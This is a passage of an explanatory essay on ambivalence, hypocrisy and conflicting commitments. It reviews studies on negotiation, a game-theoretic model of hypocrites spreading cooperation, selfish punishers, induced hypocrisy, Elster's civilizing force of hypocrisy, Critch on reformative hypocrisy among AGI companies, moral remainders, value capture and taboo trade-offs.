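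Being torn about everything may give a different impression from being torn about one hard question. In *How people perceive dispositionally (non-) ambivalent others and why it matters*, Han, Proulx and colleagues (2023) predicted that observers would see a generally ambivalent person as warmer but weaker. They asked 223 Cardiff students to imagine a game in which one player decides how many tokens to share with another. The students expected a player who said they were rarely torn to share fewer tokens than one who often felt torn.

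Negotiators can gain from a partner's apparent ambivalence, too. Rothman and Northcraft (2015), in *Unlocking integrative potential*, report three studies of negotiations in which both sides could do better by trading concessions. In one experiment, described in *Negotiation Research You Can Use* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, participants watched a silent video of an actor who looked happy, angry, ambivalent or unemotional. They then spent 30 minutes negotiating the sale of a car by instant message, supposedly with the person in the video, and could bargain over price, warranty, financing and delivery date. Pairs reached deals worth more in total when one person believed the partner was ambivalent than when the partner had seemed angry or unemotional. The comparison with happy partners was inconclusive.

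The real partner was another participant who had seen no video and had no special reason to feel ambivalent, so the better deals came from what participants believed about their partner. Participants took ambivalence as a sign of submissiveness, which seems to have encouraged them to speak up about what they wanted and look for trades.

Looking ambivalent can also put a person at a disadvantage. In Lehigh Business's podcast *Naomi Rothman on the Value — and Potential Pitfalls — of Ambivalence* (2023), Rothman describes a game in which participants watched the videos and then proposed how to split $10 with the woman they had seen. If she refused, neither would get anything. Participants kept significantly more for themselves when she had looked ambivalent, because they thought she seemed thoughtful and therefore less dominant. In another study, people who expected a mildly competitive meeting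 with her planned to be less open to her ideas if she had looked ambivalent. Rothman's explanation is that ambivalence invites others to take the lead, which is useful when they want a deal that suits both sides but harmful when they want as much as they can get. Even in the friendly negotiations, a larger total doesn't guarantee that the ambivalent person gets a larger share.

Ambivalent leaders may help their teams in a similar way. Rothman says that leaders with mixed feelings about a complex project asked their teams for more information, and the teams then performed better in the laboratory and, according to clients, at consulting firms. In three studies, Hohnsbehn found that people saw ambivalent leaders as more flexible and responsive, which encouraged followers to raise ideas and concerns. If Ruth ran the pharmacy, her doubts about a new rota might help her staff even if they made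 her sleep badly.

### Insurance against disappointment

People sometimes become ambivalent to protect themselves. Eilene Zimmerman (2016), writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, describes six studies by Taly Reich and Christian Wheeler. In one, about 240 people imagined applying to a university they loved, with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of getting in. Those with a 50% chance, the most uncertain odds, were the most ambivalent about the university. Since the researchers set the odds, this is good evidence that uncertainty produces ambivalence, at least in imagined situations.

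In another study, Reich and Wheeler made people more or less ambivalent about an imagined first home by emphasizing or downplaying its attractions. Among those who got the house, the more ambivalent people were less pleased. The researchers also followed students who were applying for real jobs. Those least certain whether they would get an offer were the most ambivalent about the job, and students who had been ambivalent felt worse about themselves if they got it. The job study is correlational because the researchers could not assign offers at random. Wheeler compares ambivalence to an insurance policy because it softens a rejection but makes a good outcome less satisfying. Whether it is worth having depends on how likely the bad outcome is, but people in these studies were most ambivalent when the odds were even, not when rejection was most likely.

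### Discomfort, delay and action

Ambivalence tends to slow people down. Schneider and Schwarz describe experiments in which people judged a topic by moving a cursor up a screen to "positive" or "negative". When a topic evoked mixed feelings, people took longer to decide, and the cursor swerved further towards the answer they ended up rejecting. The discomfort of ambivalence varies more, growing when the conflict is prominent or matters to the person, and when they have to choose. Ruth might live comfortably with mixed feelings about her job for years and feel uneasy only when the hospital asks her to sign a new contract.

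People's attitudes also predict their intentions less well when they are ambivalent. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,714 pupils in Shanghai three times, about two weeks apart. Pupils who thought well of exercise later reported stronger intentions to do it. But each extra point of favourable attitude went with 0.67 more points of intention among the less ambivalent pupils and 0.49 among the more ambivalent, about 27% less. The researchers call the effect modest, and the study can't show that ambivalence caused it. Stapels and Eyssel cite a meta-analysis that found such weakening only in people who thought they knew a lot about the subject.

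A weaker link between attitudes and behavior is bad for a pupil who would benefit from exercise, but it may help someone with a habit worth breaking. Pillaud and colleagues cite a study in which teenage smokers who were more ambivalent about smoking had a stronger desire to quit.

Ambivalent people aren't always hesitant, however. Siev and Petty asked 5,082 people, across 19 samples, how torn they felt about a political position and what they would do for it. More ambivalent people were less willing to take ordinary steps such as voting, but more willing to take extreme ones such as fighting opponents or committing violence. Average willingness to commit violence was very low, at 1.67 compared with 6.11 for voting. Part of the pattern may come from how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who tends to answer near the middle of every scale will appear torn, less willing to vote and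 more willing to commit violence. When the researchers adjusted for such habits, in the samples that allowed it, the association between ambivalence and extreme actions fell from 0.51 to 0.16 but didn't disappear. Two national surveys also showed a small association.

Siev and Petty think that people who feel unsure about a cause that matters to them are uncomfortable, and that this discomfort draws them to extreme actions, which signal certainty. If people did this to get rid of their ambivalence, persuading them that ambivalence was reasonable should remove the effect. In an experiment with 567 people, however, the effect appeared among those who thought ambivalence was justified, and it weakened when the researchers led people to think it was not. Reassuring people that their mixed feelings make sense may therefore not make extreme action less appealing.

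## Can hypocrisy help groups cooperate or reform?

Several theorists think hypocrisy can help a group start cooperating, even though it usually seems to benefit the hypocrite at other people's expense. Hypocrites may be willing to complain about people who don't do their share, which few others want to do. Suppose the pharmacists on a shift have agreed to restock the shelves before morning, but each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Complaints from colleagues might stop that, but complaining takes effort and makes enemies, and a pharmacist who never complains benefits from the full shelves as much as one who does. So each is also tempted to leave the complaining to the others, which theorists call the second-order free-rider problem.

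A pharmacist who restocks the shelves and also complains when colleagues don't takes on two burdens for the common good. One who complains but never restocks is a hypocrite, but she still takes on one of those burdens, and her complaints may get the shelves filled.

### A model in which hypocrites start the change

Korman and Vacus worked out when hypocrites can lead a whole group to cooperate. Their players could be households deciding whether to recycle, each with a fixed set of neighbours. No household benefits noticeably from a neighbour's recycling, because the benefit is spread over so many people. At the start, 99% of households are defectors, who openly don't recycle. In each round, every household adopts whichever behaviour is least burdensome given what its neighbours are doing.

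Cooperators recycle, which costs 1. Hypocrites do just enough to look like recyclers, at a small cost E<sub>h</sub>. Both press their neighbours to recycle, and nobody can tell them apart. Defectors press nobody. Each neighbour who isn't a defector imposes a cost of ρ<sub>d</sub> on a defector and a smaller cost, ρ<sub>h</sub>, on a hypocrite. Cooperators suffer no pressure. If k is the number of neighbours who aren't defectors, the total costs are:

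- cooperator: 1
- defector: ρ<sub>d</sub> × k
- hypocrite: E<sub>h</sub> + ρ<sub>h</sub> × k

The paper's own illustration sets E<sub>h</sub> at 0.2, ρ<sub>d</sub> at 0.5 and ρ<sub>h</sub> at 0.25, and gives each household four neighbours.

| Neighbours who aren't defectors | Defector pays | Hypocrite pays | Cooperator pays | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
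| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1 | Cooperate |

If even one of a household's neighbours isn't a defector, the household loses less by hypocrisy (0.45) than by defection (0.5). Hypocrisy therefore spreads, and each new hypocrite adds to the pressure on the households around her. Once all four of a hypocrite's neighbours have stopped openly defecting, she loses 1.2 by pretending, which is more than she would lose by recycling properly.

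If hypocrisy were not an option, recycling would never become common in a district where hardly anyone did it, though it would last where nearly everyone did. A defector with one recycling neighbour loses 0.5, half of what they would lose by recycling. They would need three such neighbours before recycling was clearly the smaller loss.

For any network in which everyone has Δ neighbours, Korman and Vacus proved that cooperation takes over if

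(1 − E<sub>h</sub>)/Δ < ρ<sub>h</sub> < ρ<sub>d</sub> − E<sub>h</sub>.

In the example, recycling spreads only if the pressure on hypocrites is between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.35, a household with one non-defecting neighbour would lose 0.55 as a hypocrite but only 0.5 as a defector, so it would keep defecting, and almost no household has two such neighbours at the start. At 0.15, defectors would readily become hypocrites, since they would lose 0.35 instead of 0.5, but a hypocrite pressured by all four neighbours would lose only 0.8, which is too little to make it start recycling.

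Within these limits, everyone almost certainly ends up cooperating for good, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The change takes at most 3 × D + 1 rounds, where D is the longest distance between two players. For the 50-by-50 grid with joined edges that the researchers simulated, the maximum is 151 rounds. In the simulations, hypocrisy peaked before cooperation took over. When the researchers removed the option of hypocrisy, the players kept defecting.

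The theorem supports only limited tolerance of hypocrites. None are left by the end, except in the case with a pressure of 0.15, where hardly anyone recycles. An AI that shielded people's hypocrisy from all criticism would push a group towards that outcome.

This model also assumes that applying pressure has no overall cost, because it improves a person's reputation. That assumption removes the second-order problem, so Korman and Vacus built another version in which pressure does have a cost. For example, recycling might cost 0.8 and pressing one's neighbours 0.2. Each neighbour who applies pressure then adds 0.25 to a person's cost if she doesn't recycle and another 0.25 if she doesn't press others. These values leave the costs in the table unchanged. A new type of player, who recycles but stays quiet, has a cost of 0.8 + 0.25k, which is never the lowest.

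Cooperation takes over in this version if two conditions hold. Applying pressure must reduce a player's payoff by less than the penalty that one neighbour imposes for failing to apply it (0.2 against 0.25), and recycling must reduce it by less than the penalties that all the neighbours together impose for not recycling (0.8 against 1). Ruth's colleagues would therefore have to hold it against her if she kept quiet about the shelves. The model also lets a player impose both kinds of punishment for a single loss of payoff, whereas real people may complain about a neighbour's rubbish without thinking to complain about a neighbour's silence.

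### Cheats who punish cheats

Cheats can have selfish reasons to punish other cheats. The evolutionary biologists Omar Tonsi Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson modelled such "selfish punishers" in 2008. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* explains that a cheat lives off altruists, so she does best as the only cheat in the group. Steroids give an athlete an edge only if competitors don't take them, which may be why some of the harshest critics of doping turn out to be users. Among tree wasps, some workers lay eggs but sting other workers that try to do the same. Ruth's phone rule may serve her similarly, since she can enjoy a dinner where everyone else pays attention even while she reads her messages.

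According to Binghamton University, Eldakar and Wilson took the idea from a study of people, in which those most likely to cheat were also most likely to punish other cheats. They see this as a division of labour in which altruists let the selfish punishers exploit them and the punishers keep other cheats in check, so nobody has to both behave well and punish others. *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007) reported an earlier simulation in which altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, as one would expect from this division of labour.

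This arrangement may be a bad deal for the altruists. Wilson told Scientific American that the mix of cheats and cooperators the model produces isn't necessarily the best one. Pete Richerson, who studies the evolution of cooperation, added that armed men who start by enforcing contracts can end up running a protection racket. Wilson replied that groups with more altruists are more likely to survive, but this kind of group selection has gone in and out of favour among biologists. The simulations also produced fewer selfish punishers when punishment required little sacrifice, because many others then punished too. People can punish with little sacrifice through gossip or ostracism, so they may need hypocritical enforcers less than wasps do.

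Selfish punishers may matter most at the beginning. Eldakar, Gallup and Driscoll (2013), in *When hawks give rise to doves*, found that punishment could spread through a selfish population if the punishers were selfish too. Altruistic punishers could not get established at first, because they bore the burden of punishing while cheats exploited them, but they could move in once selfish punishers had made room for altruists. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, had already concluded that getting others to cooperate is surprisingly robust compared with cooperating oneself. Hypocrisy might therefore help collective action begin and survive hard times.

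If hypocrisy is only a stage on the way to cooperation, a group that already cooperates has little reason to preserve it, except perhaps for use in the hard times Heckathorn describes. The 2008 model gives more reason to keep it, because in that model selfish members continue to do the punishing, which the altruists don't do.

### Noticing one's own hypocrisy

Psychologists have found that people can improve when they notice their own hypocrisy. Their method, induced hypocrisy, has two steps. In *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, for example, participants first wrote a short essay in favour of protecting the environment, with seven quotations, supposedly from public figures, to inspire them. They then privately recalled what they had done in the past month that might have harmed the environment, and ticked their lapses on a list that included short car trips. A control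 group recalled beneficial behaviour instead.

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies, nine of them unpublished. Inducing hypocrisy strengthened people's intentions to follow the standard and changed their behaviour. Psychologists have long supposed that this happens because people feel uncomfortable about the gap between their words and actions, but too few studies measured discomfort to test this. *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* describes a newer explanation, that people are closing the gap between their behaviour and a social norm.

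It is also uncertain whether the preaching is necessary. Priolo and colleagues found that reminding people of their lapses could be enough. But *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 studies that made the standard very prominent with 19 that did so only weakly. The effect was moderate in the first group and weak or not significant in the second, so the preaching may matter if it is emphatic enough.

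These experiments support preserving high standards more than preserving hypocrisy. Participants changed because someone confronted them with an inconsistency and they then reduced it. An assistant that used this method on Ruth would press her to resolve the conflict by asking why phone-free dinners matter and then how often she had read her messages at the table that week. But the method needs a gap between standard and conduct, so it wouldn't work if Ruth had already dropped the phone rule to match her habits.

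People can also get rid of the discomfort without changing their behaviour. Yousaf and Gobet, in *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, had participants advocate religious practices they had recently neglected. Participants felt more guilt and shame, but in a second experiment, a task that let people affirm their religious side removed those feelings. Others may rationalise their behaviour. *Consistent or inconsistent?*, a paper on environmental behaviour, notes that earlier studies had not used the method to learn which rationalisations people use.

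### The language of the common good

Hypocrisy might also improve what people propose in public. The political theorist Jon Elster noticed that people who care only about their own interests often have to argue as if they cared about everyone's. According to ArgLab, a research group on argumentation, he called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000).

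Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) has many examples from the writing of constitutions. Large parties want majority voting because it favours them, but they defend it as the way to get a stable government. Small parties want proportional elections for the same reason, but they talk about democracy and broad representation. The pretence may then constrain them, because a small party that has called proportional elections a matter of fairness will look opportunistic if it drops the argument once it has grown large.

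Elster adds that this works only because some people mean what they say. If the public interest never moved anyone, nobody would gain by appealing to it. His best example of sincerity is Václav Havel's group in Czechoslovakia after the fall of communism. Majority voting would have let them sweep the elections, but they chose a proportional system because they wanted every political tendency, including the Communists, to be represented in parliament.

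But having to sound virtuous in public can make a debate worse. Speakers in the French assembly of 1789 always appealed to the public interest, but many of them spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. The radicals insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate their opponents' names in Paris. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, and its records contain both very hard bargaining and some exceptionally good discussion. James Madison later explained that delegates who had taken positions in public would have thought consistency required them to keep those positions. Elster recommends combining private committee meetings with public full sessions.

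James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, suggested in the 1970s that hypocrisy could also be a stage in a person's moral improvement. Someone who behaves badly but professes good intentions may be experimenting with becoming good, and March thought it more sensible to encourage the experiment than to insult it.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues are less encouraging. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) describes how participants each assigned an attractive task and a dull one between themselves and another person. When the researchers didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 people took the attractive task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. When the researchers suggested flipping a coin, 10 of 20 did so, and nine of them took the attractive task. A fair coin would favour at least nine out of ten people only about 1% of the time, so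 some of them almost certainly ignored the result. The groups were small, but the people who flipped a coin were clearly no fairer than those who hadn't been told about that option.

Someone may flip a coin sincerely hoping to win, and start looking for excuses to cheat only after losing. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, found no support for the idea that people falsified the flip because social standards weren't prominent enough. People seem to know the standard but avoid measuring themselves against it. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, documented the importance of this kind of self-deception in two studies. It would help explain why induced hypocrisy works, since that method makes people carry out the comparison they have been avoiding. It also suggests that March's experiment in becoming good can go on indefinitely if nobody asks about the results.

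### Honest and dishonest hypocrites

People may dislike hypocrites mainly because hypocrites deceive them. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that when someone condemns a misdeed, listeners take it as a sign that she doesn't commit it herself, so a hypocrite gets credit for behaving better than she does.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In one, 619 people read about characters such as a runner on a team where someone was doping and a student in a class where someone had cheated. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemning a misdeed improved characters' reputations even more than saying outright that they hadn't done it. When a character turned out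 to have downloaded music illegally, participants thought worse of him if he had condemned the practice than if he had lied about doing it.

The most useful finding for groups is that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Confessing to a different but equally serious misdeed didn't help. It seems that people can keep defending a standard they fail to meet without losing much goodwill, as long as they are open about failing. Many of the students Alicke and colleagues questioned called a father who was open about his failings a hypocrite, but the label may not always express much dislike.

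In *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) defends a kind of honest hypocrisy, using the example of companies that build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do). A reformative hypocrite says that nobody should be allowed to build AGI without regulation, builds it anyway, and openly campaigns for regulation while making money from AGI. Critch thinks this can do more good than abstaining, because it uses resources from a harmful activity to oppose that activity.

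An "erosive" hypocrite also says that unregulated AGI shouldn't be allowed, but weakens that norm by dismissing regulation as hopeless. Dishonest hypocrites either build AGI in secret or publicly call for regulation while privately undermining it. Critch admits that dishonest companies can pass for reformative ones for a long time, so he wants critics to examine closely what a company does and to reward honesty only when it is backed by action for reform.

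It can be hard to know how long to wait for promised action. The Czech constitution of 1992 provided for a Senate, but Elster reports that three years later nobody had scheduled elections to it, because the sitting deputies wanted to keep rivals from gaining public attention. Critics of AI companies suspect something similar. *What just happened?* argues that research presented as making AI safe helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety".

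The AI researcher David Krueger gave a more charitable account to a Canadian parliamentary committee (recorded on openparliament.ca). He said that the companies' warnings about human extinction were not a publicity stunt, since such worries predate OpenAI and Anthropic by decades. In his view, company heads are afraid of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can. Even if he is right that they are sincere, this doesn't make them reformative hypocrites, because a frightened executive who tells everyone that regulation is hopeless is engaging in what Critch calls erosive hypocrisy.

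### How realistic are the models?

In the recycling model, the change can start only if hypocrites face less pressure than defectors. Korman and Vacus treat pressure as the risk of being caught multiplied by the penalty. The studies by Jordan and colleagues suggest that people punish an exposed hypocrite more severely than someone who did the same thing without preaching, so hypocrites' risk of being caught must be low enough to offset the harsher penalty. In the worked example, if the penalty for hypocrites were twice the penalty for defectors, neighbours would have to catch hypocrites between 20% and 30% as often as defectors. Anything that exposed hypocrites more often, including AI, could prevent the change from starting.

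Critch's honest hypocrites don't fit this mechanism, because they have given up the disguise. With one disapproving neighbour, such a person would lose the defector's 0.5 plus another 0.2 for joining in, and would do better to defect quietly. They would need some other incentive, such as the rewards Critch asks critics to give them.

Another assumption of the model is that pressure from a hypocrite works as well as pressure from a real cooperator. This may be the weakest assumption, because midway through the change most of the people demanding cooperation are hypocrites, and their neighbours may start to suspect it. If suspicion halved the effect of their demands, a hypocrite surrounded by four other hypocrites would lose 0.2 + 4 × 0.125 = 0.7, which is too little to ever make her switch to recycling, so the group would stay hypocritical.

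The results depend less on some other assumptions. Players in the model know exactly how well each option serves them and always choose the best one, so Korman and Vacus also simulated players who chose at random 5% of the time. Cooperation still required ρ<sub>h</sub> to be above its lower limit. The upper limit was less strict, and on random networks cooperation often emerged even when pressure on hypocrites exceeded it. Starting with 80% defectors instead of 99% also made cooperation easier. The model therefore gives stronger evidence that too little pressure on hypocrites can prevent cooperation than that too much can.

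These are all simulations, and evidence about how real people enforce standards is mixed. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* observes that people in laboratories often punish cheats at their own expense, but that this behaviour is hard to find elsewhere. Real punishers often gain something, such as a good reputation. That makes Eldakar and Wilson's self-interested enforcers more believable, though it doesn't show that such enforcers cause others to cooperate.

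The models also do not account for whether the standard is worth enforcing. Korman and Vacus's formulas would be the same if recycling did no good, so hypocrites could spread a harmful custom by the same two steps, each demanding that the neighbours observe it while privately doing as little of it as possible. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports computer experiments in which rewards for serving the common good led groups to enforce norms that worked against it.

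## What do conflicting commitments do for a person?

On Thursday evening Ruth can keep her promise to her father or her promise to her daughter, but not both. Much of the case for valuing such conflicts comes from philosophy. Some philosophers think a person who felt no conflict in Ruth's position would be missing something about her situation, while others think a divided person works against herself. Most of the psychological evidence is narrower and concerns how people judge trade-offs between things they value.

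### More than one thing that matters

Value pluralism is the view that several things matter fundamentally, and that none of them is just a means to another or a form of it. Its best-known defender, the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argued that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy conflict, and that people sometimes have to give up something important whatever they choose. If only pleasure mattered, Ruth could in principle add up the pleasure on each side, and she would have no more to regret than someone who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note. A pluralist thinks the option she rejects may contain something that the better option does not replace.

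Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because on this reading of Berlin, outcomes have no complete ranking. Anyone who builds a utility function anyway must choose arbitrary weights, leave out some values, or let the ranking change with context until it is no longer transitive.

Pluralism doesn't by itself rule out a utility function, because two values can lack a common unit and still have an order, as they do if Ruth always puts a fall before a play. It rules one out only if some pairs of options stay unranked, or if, as the philosopher Ruth Chang argues, some options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal.

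### What the losing promise leaves behind

Bernard Williams's 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency* compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose Ruth believes that the play starts at six, then finds a note saying seven. If she decides the note is right, she drops the first belief and has no reason to miss it. But if she wants both to swim and to sleep, and she sleeps, she may still wish she had swum. Williams thought that obligations are more like desires in this respect. When Ruth decides to go to her father, she doesn't discover that she owed her daughter nothing. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is left over, such as regret or a duty to make amends.

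Three versions of Thursday show why a ranking can leave this out. In each, Ruth scores going to her father at 10 and the alternative at 6.

| What Ruth gives up | Scores | What she does | What she owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film she wanted to see | 10 and 6 | Goes to her father | Nothing |
| The play, after her daughter has released her from the promise | 10 and 6 | Goes to her father | Nothing, though she may be sorry |
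| The play, with the promise still in force | 10 and 6 | Goes to her father | An explanation, and some way of making up for it |

Someone who knew only the scores could predict what Ruth would do on Thursday but not what she should do on Friday. A longer list of outcomes would solve this. If it distinguishes "goes to her father and apologises the next day" from "goes to her father and says nothing", a utility function can score the first higher. Remainders are therefore a reason to describe outcomes in detail and don't by themselves show that Ruth's preferences are incoherent.

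The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes a harsher case. A ship's officer in an overcrowded lifeboat beats back drowning people with an oar. He saves as many as anyone could have, but the memory torments him. If morality never really made conflicting demands on him, we would have to tell him, to be consistent, not to give it a second thought. The entry holds that this cannot be right, and that his anguish is justified as a response to what he did, whether or not it makes him a better officer. On this view, regret is like an accurate memory, which a person may have reason to keep even if it does her no good. R. B. Marcus suggested that real dilemmas have a more practical use, because they give people a reason to arrange their lives so that fewer arise. Ruth, for example, might get her father an alarm that also calls a neighbour.

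Not everyone accepts that regret shows an obligation has survived. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, reports that Williams distinguished distress at having had to do something appalling from regret at having done what one ought not to have done. An opponent can say that only the distress is appropriate for the officer. Another of Williams's examples supports the opponent. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, and it would be obtuse to tell him not to. But he broke no obligation, so such a feeling can't prove that there was one. The duty to make amends is better evidence that an obligation survives, because it is hard to see why Ruth would owe her daughter an explanation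 if the promise had lapsed.

Williams also faces a logical objection because, to avoid a contradiction, he gave up the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks this gives up too much. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight or to do alternative service, and that Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Smith clearly ought to do alternative service, but that conclusion depends on combining the two duties. Beirlaen would let people combine duties whenever they can fulfil both. Ruth then ought to keep each promise, but she has no duty to keep both on Thursday, when she can't. If the play were on Friday, she ought to keep both. This allows consistent reasoning about conflicting duties but, as Matchett points out, doesn't tell anyone which one to act on.

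### Should a person take sides with herself?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people should try to be wholehearted, which they can be even if their desires conflict. His unwilling addict craves a drug but fully sides with his wish to stop, so he knows what he wants even when he gives in. Frankfurt called people "ambivalent" when they are divided about which of their desires they want to win. Ruth is ambivalent in this sense if she stands behind both her wish to resign and her wish to stay. Whichever she chooses, she acts against something she stands for, and she may keep reversing her decisions. Frankfurt admitted that a wholehearted person may still be wicked.

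Patricia Marino denies that it is irrational or self-defeating to care about things that conflict. Amélie Rorty argued that ambivalence is often the appropriate and responsible attitude, and that people can use it constructively, often with others' help, by looking for a course of action that respects both sides. D. Justin Coates goes further, arguing that if several things really are valuable and a person can't have them all, being torn may be part of responding well to them. Someone who became wholehearted by ceasing to care about one of them would be more unified but would understand her situation less well.

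Frankfurt's worry is partly about what happens to divided people, so evidence could support it. Ambivalent people tend to decide more slowly, and their attitudes predict their intentions less well. But those studies asked about mixed feelings towards things such as exercise, which a person can have while knowing which feeling she sides with. The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Ruth has to choose where to go on Thursday, and delaying until the play is over would help nobody. She therefore has a reason to settle on an action, but she can do so without deciding that her father matters more than her daughter.

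### Clear values and what they leave out

A person can also escape a conflict by adopting a simpler goal. The first example in *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) is a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a European holiday with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear count of their steps, but no such number for art or friendship.

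Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meet a simplified version of those values, usually from an institution, and let it dominate their reasoning without adapting it to themselves. The best evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because one school might specialise in corporate work and another in helping poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions the sociologists studied seemed to assume the aim was to get into the highest-ranked school. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that pursued other missions fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so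 most gave those missions up.

The schools were responding to incentives, but in Nguyen's view, many of the students had changed what they cared about. The change can also be harder to see. If Ruth's hospital publicly ranked its staff by prescriptions filled per hour, she might still say she cared about patients while judging each shift by her rank.

Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture always does more harm than good. Captured values are clear and easy to justify to others, and a Fitbit does get people walking. A person can also use a number without being captured by it if she stops every few months to ask whether it still serves what she wanted. But capture makes her values less sensitive, because institutions can easily count steps but not the pleasure of canoeing across a quiet lake.

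These cases are better evidence against simple values than against coherent ones. John and Shelley could have given weight to opera, friendship and steps and still had preferences that one utility function could describe. The law school study also didn't test whether applicants who agonised ended up happier. Still, people who tidy up their values may be tempted to keep whatever is easiest to measure. Williams thought that people had too few ethical ideas, and that moral theorists made a related mistake by assuming they had too many.

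### Can one value be worked out from another?

People can often infer some facts about the world from others. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid containing a single x. If the x is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row, then it is not in the right-hand column. Someone given a list of these facts with the last one missing could infer it from the others. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that language models could overcome gaps and errors in their training data in this way, because all true things belong to a "relatively simple web of truth".

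Queloz doubts that this works for truths about how people ought to live. If pluralists are right, such truths needn't support one another as the facts about the grid do, and some may conflict. Even if Ruth is right to put her father's fall before the play, it doesn't follow that she should put his loneliness before it, or that her colleague should choose as she did. It would therefore be harder for a model to fill the gaps in what it had learned about values, and people could rely on it less to deliberate for them. Queloz concludes that human agency has a larger role in practical thought. If so, conflicts between commitments give Ruth some room to decide for herself what kind of daughter and mother she will be.

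The argument is only as strong as the case for pluralism, and Queloz says that truth about values is "largely" unsystematic, so some of it could be systematic. The argument is also about what is true about values, so Ruth's own judgments could still be quite regular, and therefore easy for a model to learn, even if no system of moral truths lay behind them.

### Trades that people refuse to consider

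People treat some values as if it were wrong even to weigh them against others. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) uses "taboo trade-off" for a choice between a sacred value, such as a life, and an ordinary one, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred values.

In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones, though libertarians hardly minded either. Liberals and conservatives were also keener to campaign against a fictitious plan to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they were asked after reading the list (about 5.6 out of 7) rather than before (4.4). Tetlock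 and colleagues think the list made people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values, but they accept that it may simply have made the threat look more real.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. Readers' outrage, again from 1 to 7, was as follows.

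| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Thought long and hard |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: spent the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Two boys: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Two boys: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

When Robert chose to save Johnny instead of saving money, readers were more than twice as outraged if he had needed to think about it. When he had to choose between two boys, they were angrier if he had found the decision easy. They seem to have wanted him to feel conflicted about choosing between children, but not about choosing between a child and money.

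Tetlock and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability. On this account, part of being a friend or a parent is refusing to put a price on the friendship or the child, so someone who starts comparing has already damaged the relationship. If so, refusing benefits Ruth by letting her be a certain kind of mother, and perhaps by leading others to trust her. But the experiment measured what readers thought of Robert, so it can't show that refusing to compare makes anyone a better parent or manager. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people who call a value infinitely important may choose quite differently in practice. The refusal isn't incoherent in itself, because "Save the child, whatever the money could buy" is a ranking, and a utility function can describe it over a finite list of options.

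### Orderly compromises

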